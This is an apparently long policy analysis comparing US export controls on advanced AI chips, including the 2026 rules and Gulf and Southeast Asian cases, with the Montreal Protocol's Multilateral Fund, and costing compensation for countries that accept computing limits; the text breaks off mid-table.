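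The American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. They also promised to align their security rules with American ones and to prevent chips from being diverted. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would allow the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but the governments did not publish that figure. If the chips were GB300s, 500,000 of them would be 38 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a country.

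In May 2025, Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and that November it raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. These totals cover many industries besides AI, and it is hard to know how much of the money Saudi investors would have put into American assets anyway.

The US government approved much smaller quantities than those reported. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, if they met security and reporting requirements. Even so, each company's allowance was about 2.7 times the old cap for an entire country, and larger than the limit a national validated end user would have had at the end of 2025.

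Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a further condition in licences that let Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, supply the Emirates. The Emirates had to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar spent on it at home. The article concludes that such terms would make American chips twice as expensive for buyers in other countries.

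That overstates the cost, because an investor owns what it pays for. Suppose an Emirati fund must invest $1 billion in an American data centre that earns 6% a year, when its best alternative would have earned 8%. The condition costs the fund $20 million a year. If the fund would have chosen the American data centre anyway, the condition costs it nothing.

The cost is much higher for a country without spare capital. A government that borrowed the $1 billion at 10% and earned 6% on it would lose $40 million a year, if it could find a lender at all. The investment condition therefore suits rich oil exporters and would shut out most Article 5 parties. It also moves capital from the buyer's country to the United States, whereas the Multilateral Fund moves money from rich countries to poorer ones.

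### The draft rule reported in 2026

In 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning the Gulf terms into a general rule. It confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach but gave few details. The table shows the terms reported by Tom's Hardware, converted at the rates used for the country caps.

| Size of purchase | In H100s | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Up to 3,800 | Faster approval |
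| Medium-sized clusters | More than 3,800 | Permission before applying for a licence, disclosure of business activities, possible American inspections |
| 200,000 GB300s or more, for one owner in one country | At least 758,000 | Investment in American AI infrastructure, and security assurances between governments |

The draft would have sorted buyers by the size of their purchases instead of by country. Even the 18 allies in the Diffusion Rule's Tier 1 would have needed permission for more than 1,000 GB300s. Developing countries could no longer have complained of second-class status, and few of them would ever have bought enough chips for investment to become compulsory. But a national computing centre with 2,000 GB300s would have had to show its records to American officials and perhaps let them inspect the site.

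The department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The investment condition in the draft is still only a reported proposal. BIS did not include one in its summary of the rule it issued that November.

### The rule of November 2026

In mid-November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule removed the worldwide licence requirement on which the country caps depended. This was an improvement for countries like Kenya, whose companies can now buy advanced chips without a cap and mostly without a licence, though BIS can add countries to its list of diversion risks.

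Other countries did worse. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries that BIS already treated as security risks. These groups include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so Gulf buyers still need individual approvals.

BIS also required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which are Article 5 parties and had been in Tier 2. Chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt as long as the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Diffusion Rule had also favoured American cloud companies, but it required them to get approval as validated end users and keep most of their computing power in Tier 1. BIS's summary of the new exemption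 lists reporting as the only condition.

A separate part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 = about 758 H100s

Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers, at about 200 GB300s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS combines the totals for data centres that are networked to work as one.

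By industry standards, 758 H100s are not many. They need about one megawatt, at 1.4 kilowatts each, whereas CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia. Some of ByteDance's use may be exempt because the rule does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show people.

Operators had good reason to think this business was legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies now have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". A Malaysian operator could lose a customer it had accepted lawfully,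 and the rule offers no compensation for data halls left unused.

Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, Article 5 parties had nine years between the Fund's creation and their CFC freeze, and the Fund could pay existing businesses for equipment they had to scrap early.

BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might penalise them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. A government with few inspectors could struggle to prove that it was failing to catch smugglers rather than tolerating them. The ozone treaty at least gives an Article 5 party a hearing before any penalty if promised help has not arrived.

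### Diversion as the stated reason

The US government justified the five-country requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In a recent case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At $25,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy 300,000 H100s, six times the old cap for a country.

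Indonesian officials found suggestive physical evidence, server racks with their chips missing, when they raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist.

Domestic politics probably affected the timing. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the department issued the rule without first asking for comments. Foreign governments and companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

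The Megaspeed case does not explain why Brazil is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not giving a reason. It suggests the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where a data centre for TikTok is under construction. Brazil's government cannot easily remove the risk because nobody has told it what the risk is.

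### How the five countries responded

None of the five governments refused to cooperate. Singapore's government defended the country's reputation, said it did not condone companies using a link with Singapore to break other countries' laws, and began talks with American officials. A Thai vice minister said Thailand did not want to become a transit point for American goods going to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia's government asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. Brazil's federal government began assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

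Queiroz (2026) warns in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could affect the Brazilian government's plan to buy a supercomputer, as well as private data centres that the government has encouraged through a programme called Redata. The government may therefore need American permission to buy a machine that an American company could install in Brazil without a licence.

Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, told Mustaffa that investors had not left but that projects relying on Chinese customers might struggle to raise money. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project guessed, within days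 of the rule, that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise. The same source said that operators reserve extra electricity to lock in the price, so some of this capacity may have been speculative to begin with.

The Malaysian government has also taken on enforcement work. Before BIS announced the rule, the government was already considering a law to let officials monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Customs officers were checking whether chips had been re-exported. After the announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that any tenant had re-exported chips illegally,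 according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Malaysia's investment agency was assigned to tell operators not to serve the listed companies.

Malaysian industry leaders wanted clearer guidance on US chip rules and aid to cushion the effect on firms, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Under the ozone treaty, a government could take a request like this to the Multilateral Fund, but Malaysia has no international fund to ask for help with the chip rules.

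The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept terms that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He seems to have been talking about a wider negotiation, because that condition covers chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November licence requirement covers chips arriving at data centres.

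He told parliament that Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry, and he pointed to a $15 billion project by Google. American investment may be worth more to Malaysia than any compliance grant. But Google invests where it expects a profit, and the American government has not promised that Google will stay if Malaysia enforces the rules.

### Loans for American AI

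The nearest thing to financial help from Washington is the American AI Exports Program. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on its rivals' technology. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, AI models, security and applications for particular countries. The government could then help the chosen packages with several kinds of public finance:

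- The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers of American goods, or guarantee their loans, which means that it repays the lender if the buyer does not.
- The Development Finance Corporation can lend to projects in developing countries, buy shares in them and insure them against political risks.
- The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies and technical assistance.

These agencies and their powers already existed, and an executive order cannot give them new money. For example, before the programme began, the Development Finance Corporation had agreed to lend up to $300 million to Africa Data Centres, a company with sites in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. The loan shows that American public finance can reach data centres in poorer countries, but it was for ordinary data centres and was unrelated to accepting limits on chips.

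A loan helps a buyer much less than its size suggests. In a hypothetical example that leaves out fees, a Kenyan company buys $100 million of American equipment. It pays $15 million itself, borrows the other $85 million with an official guarantee, and repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments.

| | Ordinary loan at 10% | Guaranteed loan at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | $85 million | $85 million |
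| Total interest | $25.5 million | $15.3 million |
| Total repaid | $110.5 million | $100.3 million |

The guarantee saves the company $10.2 million. It is worth more if no bank would have lent without it, because the project could not have gone ahead otherwise. But the company still has to repay $100.3 million, even if its chips are out of date before the last instalment.

A grant for compliance costs, by contrast, would require nothing in return. If the Kenyan company had to spend $3 million on secure rooms, staff checks and customer records, a fund modelled on the ozone treaty's would pay the agreed part of that sum. The government could also claim the cost of its inspectors, whether or not anyone in Kenya bought American chips.

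The Multilateral Fund pays factories to stop using a chemical, whereas an export loan pays out only when the buyer takes the product. A country that agreed to have fewer chips would therefore qualify for less help, and one that could not get a licence would qualify for none. The executive order requires the packages to comply with American export controls, so Malaysia or Brazil could get a loan for an American package and still need a licence if the chips were going to a local company.

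Export credit could pay for some compliance work if the government let borrowers include it, though they would have to repay the money. The order already lists security measures among the parts of a package, so a buyer might finance better locks and monitoring along with the chips.

### Whether access counts as payment

American officials can answer that access to the technology is itself the benefit. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the Diffusion Rule as a way to ensure that destinations willing to accept security measures would receive the most advanced American models and the chips to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pairs the November restrictions with a similar commitment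 to promote American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use.

The argument for this is reasonable. American companies design chips that few others can match, and the United States has no general duty to sell them. A hospital that pays $1 million for chips may get far more than $1 million of use from them. If a government can keep that benefit by hiring some inspectors and turning away a few suspicious customers, it gains more than it gives up, even without a grant.

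Buyers object that they already pay for this benefit. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct costs of making and delivering its products. Buyers also pay for security and reporting and accept delays, while the United States gets the diversion controls it wanted and American companies get the revenue.

Whether access to chips counts as compensation depends on what a country could have bought without the rules. Before January 2025, Malaysian companies could buy advanced chips without a licence, so permission to buy some of them now cannot compensate Malaysia for the new restriction. Buyers in the Emirates already needed licences, so the access they gained under the 2025 agreement was a new benefit, and the Emirates promised investment and tighter security in exchange.

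The ozone treaty kept purchases separate from compensation. For example, French companies' sales of CFCs to Article 5 parties during the grace period did not count towards France's contribution to the Multilateral Fund.

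## Why the ozone bargain was accepted and how well it held

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries a ten-year delay and banned trade with states that stayed outside, but it did not set up a fund. Most developing countries did not join. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counts only three large users of CFCs among the developing countries that had joined by 1989: Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

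At first, the countries outside the treaty did the ozone layer little harm. The 60 parties of June 1990 accounted for more than 90% of the world's production and use of the chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). China and India together had used about 49,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986, roughly 4% of the world total. But fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned a refrigerator, and China had invested in twelve CFC plants to supply the others. India's use was growing by 30% a year, fast enough to double in less than three years. DeSombre cites a forecast by the campaign group Friends of the Earth that the two countries would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008.

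### The negotiation over money

Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that China's ministries disagreed about joining the treaty. The chemicals ministry feared that newly built CFC plants would have to close and that China would have to import the substitutes. The State Planning Commission thought the country had neither the money nor the technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because treaty members would otherwise stop buying Chinese refrigerators that contained CFCs.

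The ministries decided to stay out of the treaty until it guaranteed money and technology. At the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, and India worked with China to get one.

In May 1990, United States negotiators offered to help developing countries only through existing bodies such as the World Bank, using money those bodies already had, according to Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*. They worried that a new fund would set a precedent for other problems, especially global warming. The European Community's ministers supported a fund, and on 15 June, twelve days before the London meeting, the White House dropped its opposition. John Sununu, the president's chief of staff, had led that opposition and had to announce the change.

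American officials still did not want the Fund to set a precedent. UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which created the Fund on an interim basis, therefore includes the same "without prejudice" clause as Article 10. The clause had little effect. DeSombre points out that every major global environmental agreement negotiated since has provided for similar aid.

The parties set the first budget at $160 million for 1991–93 and agreed to add $80 million for China and India if they joined. Talbot and OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) both give these figures. An earlier proposal was for $100 million. The United States pledged a quarter of the total, or $40 million without China and India and $60 million with them. Britain offered $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

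The extra $80 million came to about four cents for each person in China and India. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, complained that her country's share would be $40 million, while converting its industry might cost $600 million. Her comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $40 million covered only the first three years and the conversion would take much longer.

India and China also wanted guaranteed access to the new technology. The delegates gave developing countries the right to appeal if they did not receive it, but the industrialised countries would not make their companies give up patents. Some Western companies proposed joint ventures to make substitutes in India. DuPont, the largest American CFC maker, would enter one only if it kept control of the technology.

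At the end of the meeting, the Indian and Chinese representatives said they would recommend joining. China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991. India became a party on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*.

### The bargain as an inequality

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, explains why this combination worked in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). The payments meant that developing countries lost nothing by joining, and the threat to their trade meant that they would lose something by staying out. His argument can be written as an inequality. A state joins if:

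G + P + T > C

G is what the state gains from the ozone its own cuts protect, P is the payment it receives, T is the trade losses it avoids by joining, and C is its cost of complying. G is small for most states, even if the treaty as a whole is worth a great deal to them, because they benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not they join.

The table applies this to an imaginary developing country with its own CFC factories, with amounts in millions of dollars. The payment is less than the full cost because the Fund pays only "agreed" costs.

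| | G | P | T | Total | C | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or trade ban | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | No |
| Trade ban only | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 100 | No |
| Payment only | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 100 | No |
| Both | 20 | 60 | 30 | 110 | 100 | Yes |

A hypothetical small country that imports all its CFCs gains almost nothing from its own cuts. Complying would cost it $4 million, but it would lose $6 million if its suppliers stopped selling to it, so it joins without being paid.

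The two examples show why the 1987 terms failed. According to DeSombre, the trade ban gave importers a good reason to join, but only if the developing countries that could make CFCs joined too. Otherwise those countries could have supplied the importers in a trading bloc outside the treaty. The pressure the ban put on a country therefore depended on who else had joined. After China ratified, India had fewer potential customers and partners outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to join both to this shrinking market and to the promised payments.

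Donors face a similar calculation. With the trade ban in place, the country in the table needs a payment of just over $50 million. If its cuts are worth $200 million to the donors, any payment between those two amounts leaves both sides better off.

Donors probably gained much more than they paid. Dutch and American research institutes, cited by the OECD, estimated that the treaty as tightened by 1992 would prevent about 6,500 skin cancer cases per million Americans a year by 2100, or about 1.6 million cases a year in a population of 250 million. Only part of this benefit depended on China and India, but the United States had pledged just $20 million extra to bring them in.

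China and India could ask for money because they were able to undo other countries' cuts. Under a limit on AI chips, most developing countries would be in the position of a small importer, because they cannot make advanced chips and so could not threaten to build up a large supply outside the agreement.

### How the trade ban worked

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with states that have not joined. The London text required parties to stop importing CFCs and halons from those states in January 1990 and to stop exporting these chemicals to them in January 1993. By May 1993, most parties also had to refuse refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans, fire extinguishers and other goods from those states if they contained these chemicals.

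In the treaty, the parties threatened a third ban, on goods made with CFCs but not containing any. It could have covered products ranging from electronics to flash-frozen food. In 1993 the parties decided against it because their experts reported that detecting traces of the chemicals would be very expensive or impossible.

A state that had not joined the treaty could still avoid the bans if it sent the parties data showing that it kept to the treaty's limits and they agreed that it did. The bans therefore penalized states for exceeding the limits, which was easier to defend than penalizing them for refusing to sign.

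Exporting countries also had a reason to bring their customers into the treaty. Until 1993, a country could subtract all its exports when it calculated its consumption. From then on, it could not subtract exports to states outside the treaty, so every tonne it sold them would have counted against its own limit.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban worked. Its factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of its conversion costs were far higher than what it could expect from the Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989. Electronics makers used CFCs to clean circuit boards, so the third ban could have closed its main markets in the United States and Europe.

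South Korea joined in 1992, a year before the parties dropped that ban. In 1993 the parties placed South Korea outside Article 5 because it used too much of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person, so money is unlikely to explain why it joined.

Barrett argues that the parties never had to impose the ban they had threatened because outsiders believed the threat. Governments that had restricted their own CFC makers did not want the business to move to countries without restrictions, so they had a selfish reason to enforce the ban. He also thinks the ban was legitimate because every party had a say in the treaty and the poorer ones received compensation.

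### Payment as a condition of compliance

Article 4 put pressure on developing countries to join, while paragraphs 5 to 7 of Article 5 pressed donors to pay. Under those paragraphs, a developing country that cannot comply because it has not received the promised help can report this and hold off non-compliance proceedings until the parties next meet.

This protection is limited. The parties meet once a year, and the pause ends when they decide how to respond to the report, unless they agree to extend it. If an extension comes to a vote, it needs a majority of both the donors and the Article 5 parties, so the donors can block it. But the donors also need the Article 5 parties' support for whatever action they take instead.

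Some governments used the link between money and compliance in negotiations. In 1996 China said it would meet its obligations if it received sufficient funds and the technology it needed. In 1999, while the parties were negotiating the Fund's next budget, Malaysia said it would have to delay its planned phase-out of CFCs until more money was available.

In December 1994 the Fund was almost $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, partly because donors were paying late. Zhao and Ortolano report that Chinese officials wanted to give up the chemicals well before the deadlines, partly because they feared that rich countries would lose interest and stop paying. A recipient that expects the money to continue can gain by waiting instead.

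The United States may put these clauses to a serious test. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) reports that Congress has halted American contributions, which have historically provided about a quarter of the Fund's revenue. If the United States pays nothing for 2027–29, new contributions will fall from $360 million to about $281 million. Article 5 parties that cannot finish their projects could then plausibly claim this protection.

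According to the same paper, the damage will probably be significant but not fatal, partly because many American manufacturers still support the treaty. They want to keep access to foreign markets, and the Fund has helped them sell abroad. DeSombre similarly wrote in 2000 that much of the Fund's money buys equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in rich countries, so some of what donors pay returns to their own industries.

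### What countries did after joining

Joining did not make China and India cut their use straight away. The OECD's figures for CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, show what happened between 1986 and 1994:

| Country | Use in 1986 (tonnes) | Use in 1994 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
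| Mexico | 8,930 | 10,800 | +21% |
| Brazil | 11,300 | 7,780 | –31% |

The grace period allowed these increases. India's use grew by an average of 14% a year, about half the rate that had worried negotiators, but we cannot tell from this how much the treaty slowed that growth.

According to Zhao and Ortolano, China accounted for 30% of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances by 1997. Friends of the Earth had forecast that China and India together would reach a similar share eleven years later. But the world was using 84% less CFC than in 1986, which makes the comparison less alarming.

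DeSombre thought the Fund might encourage countries to use more ozone-depleting chemicals. A government that expects donors to pay for closing its factories loses little by letting companies build more of them. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The treaty permitted this, but the Fund's Executive Committee refused to pay for such projects and began to require evidence that a country's total use would fall.

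China missed its own targets for 1996, but it then changed its methods and met the treaty's first binding limit on CFCs, the 1999 freeze. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, an article in the *Journal of Environment and Development*, attributes much of this success to the Fund's switch from single projects to far more effective agreements covering whole industries.

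In 2000, DeSombre was still unsure whether the large developing countries would give up ozone-depleting chemicals or demand ever higher payments. Those countries have since largely given up the chemicals. Barrett wrote in 2009 that participation in the treaty was virtually full and compliance nearly perfect, and the HFC figures that governments reported for 2025 show similar compliance.

### The return of CFC-11

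Government figures can miss illegal production, as happened with CFC-11. Manufacturers had used this chemical mainly to make insulating foam, and almost all production should have ended by 2010. But in 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, a rise of roughly a quarter.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman link the increase to China, citing a 2019 study by Rigby, Park, Saito and colleagues that used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Air arriving from eastern China carried more CFC-11 than it had a few years earlier, and the researchers used wind models to estimate where the gas came from and how much was emitted. They calculated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. This explained about half of the global rise. Other parts of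 the world had too few stations to locate the rest.

The Environmental Investigation Agency had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 and said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The Fund's $150 million agreement to close China's CFC plants could not stop someone from opening an illegal one later, and illegal producers do not report their output. The emissions were equal to only about 5% of the CFCs that all Article 5 parties used in 1997. Production was probably much higher than the emissions, because foam releases the gas slowly over many years.

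The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal production, prosecuted offenders and expanded its own atmospheric monitoring. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to about their level before the rise, and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year.

The treaty's parties were fortunate that CFC-11 can be measured in the air hundreds of kilometres from its source. Without those measurements, China's official record would have looked almost perfect.

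### Money, trade bans and cheaper substitutes

The order of events suggests that money was decisive. The delay and the trade ban were already in the 1987 text, but China and India joined only after the parties had agreed on a fund. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the terms for transferring technology. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund China's dominant incentive to comply.

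But in the same few years, the trade bans were taking effect in stages, between 1990 and 1993, and large multinational companies were making clear they would replace CFCs. A country that stayed out would have been left with outdated technology and fewer places to sell its products. The OECD considered it "impossible to disaggregate" the causes. Its interpretation was that the Fund won over China and India, and that their membership then made staying out too costly for almost anyone else.

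The argument that the treaty succeeded mainly because substitutes were cheap is right about some uses of the chemicals. Many electronics companies found they could redesign production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning or none, and Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year this way. Spray cans that used hydrocarbons saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. Companies did not need grants to make changes like these, although they might have needed someone to show them how.

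In refrigeration, by contrast, DeSombre reports that many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The United States closed much of the gap with a CFC tax that rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, but in developing countries CFCs stayed legal and cheap.

The price of the chemical was a smaller obstacle than new factory equipment, which cost far more and was a large part of what the Fund paid for. Talbot gives a price of $0.50 a pound for a CFC in 1987 and a projected $3 a pound for its substitute in 1994. The difference is about $5.50 a kilogram, or $1.10 for a refrigerator that holds 200 grams. The CFC-11 case suggests that some legal alternatives still cost more than CFCs decades after the treaty began.

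The substitutes would not have arrived without the treaty. DuPont stopped looking for new ones at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when governments were negotiating limits. The treaty then guaranteed a market for whatever DuPont's chemists found. But the research began before the Fund existed, so the Fund did not prompt it.

The former communist countries of Europe offer a rough test of what happened without the Fund. They faced the same trade bans and could buy the same substitutes, but most were outside Article 5 and could not apply for its money. Russia cut its use by 75% between 1986 and 1993, while its economy was collapsing, and then missed the 1996 deadline. By 1997 a separate international fund, the Global Environment Facility, had approved almost $120 million to help eleven countries ineligible for the Multilateral Fund phase out up to 45,000 tonnes a year. The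 comparison is imperfect because these countries had weak governments and earlier deadlines than Article 5 parties, but it suggests that trade bans and substitutes were not enough where companies could not afford to convert.

Money was therefore probably decisive in getting China and India to join, and it helped many poorer countries to comply. The trade ban seems to have mattered more for South Korea and for small importers. Substitutes made the bargain affordable by lowering C. If they reduce the cost in the table from $100 million to $70 million, the payment the country needs falls from just over $50 million to just over $20 million. If the cost is $1 billion, the country needs more than $950 million, almost five times what its cuts are worth to the donors in the example, so no payment would be acceptable to both sides.

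## What compensation for limited computing power would have to cover

To price a refrigerator factory's conversion, the Multilateral Fund needs to know how much CFC the factory used, what it can use instead, what a single conversion costs and when it must stop using CFCs. A fund for countries that accept limits on AI chips would need the same kinds of information. The fund could get most of this for security equipment, but very little for the chips themselves.

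### The incremental-cost test applied to chips

An incremental cost is measured from a baseline, which is what the company or country would have used anyway. Past use was a fair guide to that baseline for CFCs, because developing countries' total use grew slowly. It is a poor guide for chips because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

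Suppose a country has 1,000 H100-equivalents in one year, 3,300 in the next and 10,890 in the third. A three-year average, the method the ozone treaty used for CFCs, gives a baseline of about 5,060, less than half of what the country already owns. Two more years of the same growth would take the country to almost 119,000 H100-equivalents.

Counting a country's existing chips is easier than estimating how many it would have had without a limit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are. For the second estimate, negotiators would have to agree on an assumed growth path, which would almost entirely determine the bill. A country that starts with 20,000 H100-equivalents and grows at the world's rate would exceed a fixed cap of 50,000 by 16,000 after one year and by 168,000 after two. A fund could instead compensate only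 for projects that already have financing and a power contract. That is much easier to check, but it would reward companies for signing contracts early and give nothing to countries without projects.

The ozone treaty also depended on substitutes that did the same job. A refrigerator with a hydrocarbon coolant keeps food as cold as one with a CFC, but the only substitute for computing power is other computing power. If an agreement limits a country's total computing power, doing the same amount of arithmetic on weaker chips uses up just as much of the limit. The Diffusion Rule allowed some substitution because it did not count chips below its performance threshold.

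Renting from abroad is usually the better substitute. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) describes compute as "highly tradable across borders". A hospital in Kampala can send a scan to a data centre in Frankfurt, unless the connection is poor or the law requires patients' records to stay in the country. But the rented chips count towards Germany's total, so renting helps only if the agreement leaves Germany room to host them. It would be most likely to do so if it limited very large training runs and left the everyday running of models alone. A country that gave up training its own advanced model could then use someone else's.

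A data centre has to replace its chips repeatedly to keep up with newer ones, whereas a refrigerator factory only has to convert once. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. A company that rents chips has to pay for as long as it needs them. The Fund covers higher running costs for a limited period. A chip fund could do the same, but the extra costs would continue after its payments stopped.

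Some compliance work is a one-off conversion. CSIS notes that many Tier 2 countries had built cheap Chinese networking equipment into their infrastructure, and that their companies would have faced scrutiny over such ties when they applied for validated end user status. An engineer can list the equipment that must be replaced, price the replacements and deduct the cost of any extra capacity, much as the Fund's engineers do in a refrigerator factory.

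The CFC phase-out ended in 2010, after which a company that had converted no longer had legal competitors using CFCs. A country with a cap on its AI chips would compete with uncapped countries for as long as the cap lasted, and its disadvantage would probably grow. Negotiators could at least have the compensation and the cap expire together after three years, and allow the parties to renew them only together. Donors would then know what they owed for each period, but not how many periods they would have to pay for.

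### The cost of complying

A payment could cover three losses: the cost of complying with the limit, the extra cost of getting computing power from a second-best source, and the growth a country forgoes because it has too little computing power.

Compliance costs include security, reporting and inspection. CSIS counts 19 certification and policy requirements, ranging from vetting staff to disposing of old equipment, for a universal validated end user under the Diffusion Rule. A fund could ask for invoices for this work and compare them with those from similar sites.

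Checking where the chips are may be fairly cheap. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that such a system could run in software and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

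Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, compared this method with sending inspectors. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, they found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). They still recommend sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not Johor Bahru from Singapore, just across a causeway. The article also describes a new Nvidia requirement for location checks at specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, but Nvidia has given no start date. If companies do most of the checking, governments will mainly have to pay for officials,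 training and visits to suspicious sites.

### The extra cost of a second-best source

A country that cannot have the chips it wants may rent chips abroad or buy weaker ones. The loss is then:

Extra cost = (price of the permitted source – price of the barred source) × amount used

The table compares owning an H100 with renting one for a year. It uses Epoch AI's 2025 chip price of $26,000. The rent is the March 2026 price for a one-year contract, from The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026). The other figures are assumptions, and the example leaves out interest.

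| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
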